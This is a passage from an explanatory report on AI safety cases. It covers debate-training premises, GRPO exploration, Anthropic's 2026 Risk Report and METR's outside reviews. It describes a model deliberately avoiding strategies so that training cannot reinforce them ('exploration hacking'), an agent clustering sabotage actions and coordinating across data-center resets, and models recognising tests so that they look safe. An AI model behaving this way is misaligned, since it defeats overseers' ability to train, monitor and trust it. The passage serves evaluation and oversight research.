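| Debaters with realistic computing power can play near-optimally | A mathematical proof | The best-known results assume unlimited computing power |
| Training has settled | More training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | Training can settle at a poor solution |
| The training method can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Proofs for much simpler games | Debates between language models are far more complex |
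| Training settled at the global equilibrium and not elsewhere | Guarantees that the model hasn't left better strategies untried | No one knows how to provide robust guarantees |

A flat training curve is weak evidence for the last premise. In GRPO, a strategy that the model tries once in 10,000 responses appears in only about 0.16 percent of groups of 16. If the model never tries the strategy, training can't directly reinforce it, however much reward it would earn. A capable model might avoid a strategy deliberately so that training won't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap.

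The argument uses a measured error rate in its fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company resets its data center, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the company would expect 10 bad actions per run, and if errors were independent, 50 in one run would be extraordinarily unlikely. But an agent that committed 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others would have the same average error rate. The company therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. Buhl and colleagues warn that the argument fails if the agent can coordinate across resets.

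The third claim also depends on the training program, since the company must show that it configured the continued training correctly. The kind of error that code-level tests detect could undermine the safety case even if the theory of debate were sound. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they value the sketch mainly for identifying the missing evidence.

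*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on established safety engineering to criticize this line of research, because alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after developers have built it. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In a training program, developers would choose the estimator and monitors with the safety claim in mind, instead of looking for supporting evidence after training.

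### Outside review of a company's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed argument of this kind. One of the eight claims in its misalignment section is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of the current models' training, and its alignment tests. The training analysis alone supports only a rating of "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall claim depends on combining several kinds of evidence. These can share a weakness, because a model that recognized tests could look safe in the current assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common awareness of evaluations among the report's limitations.

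In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra wants independent investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show the practical limits of outside review. For the October review of the misalignment section, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so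 METR's greater access didn't give readers the means to check its judgment.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if their test results stay the same. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
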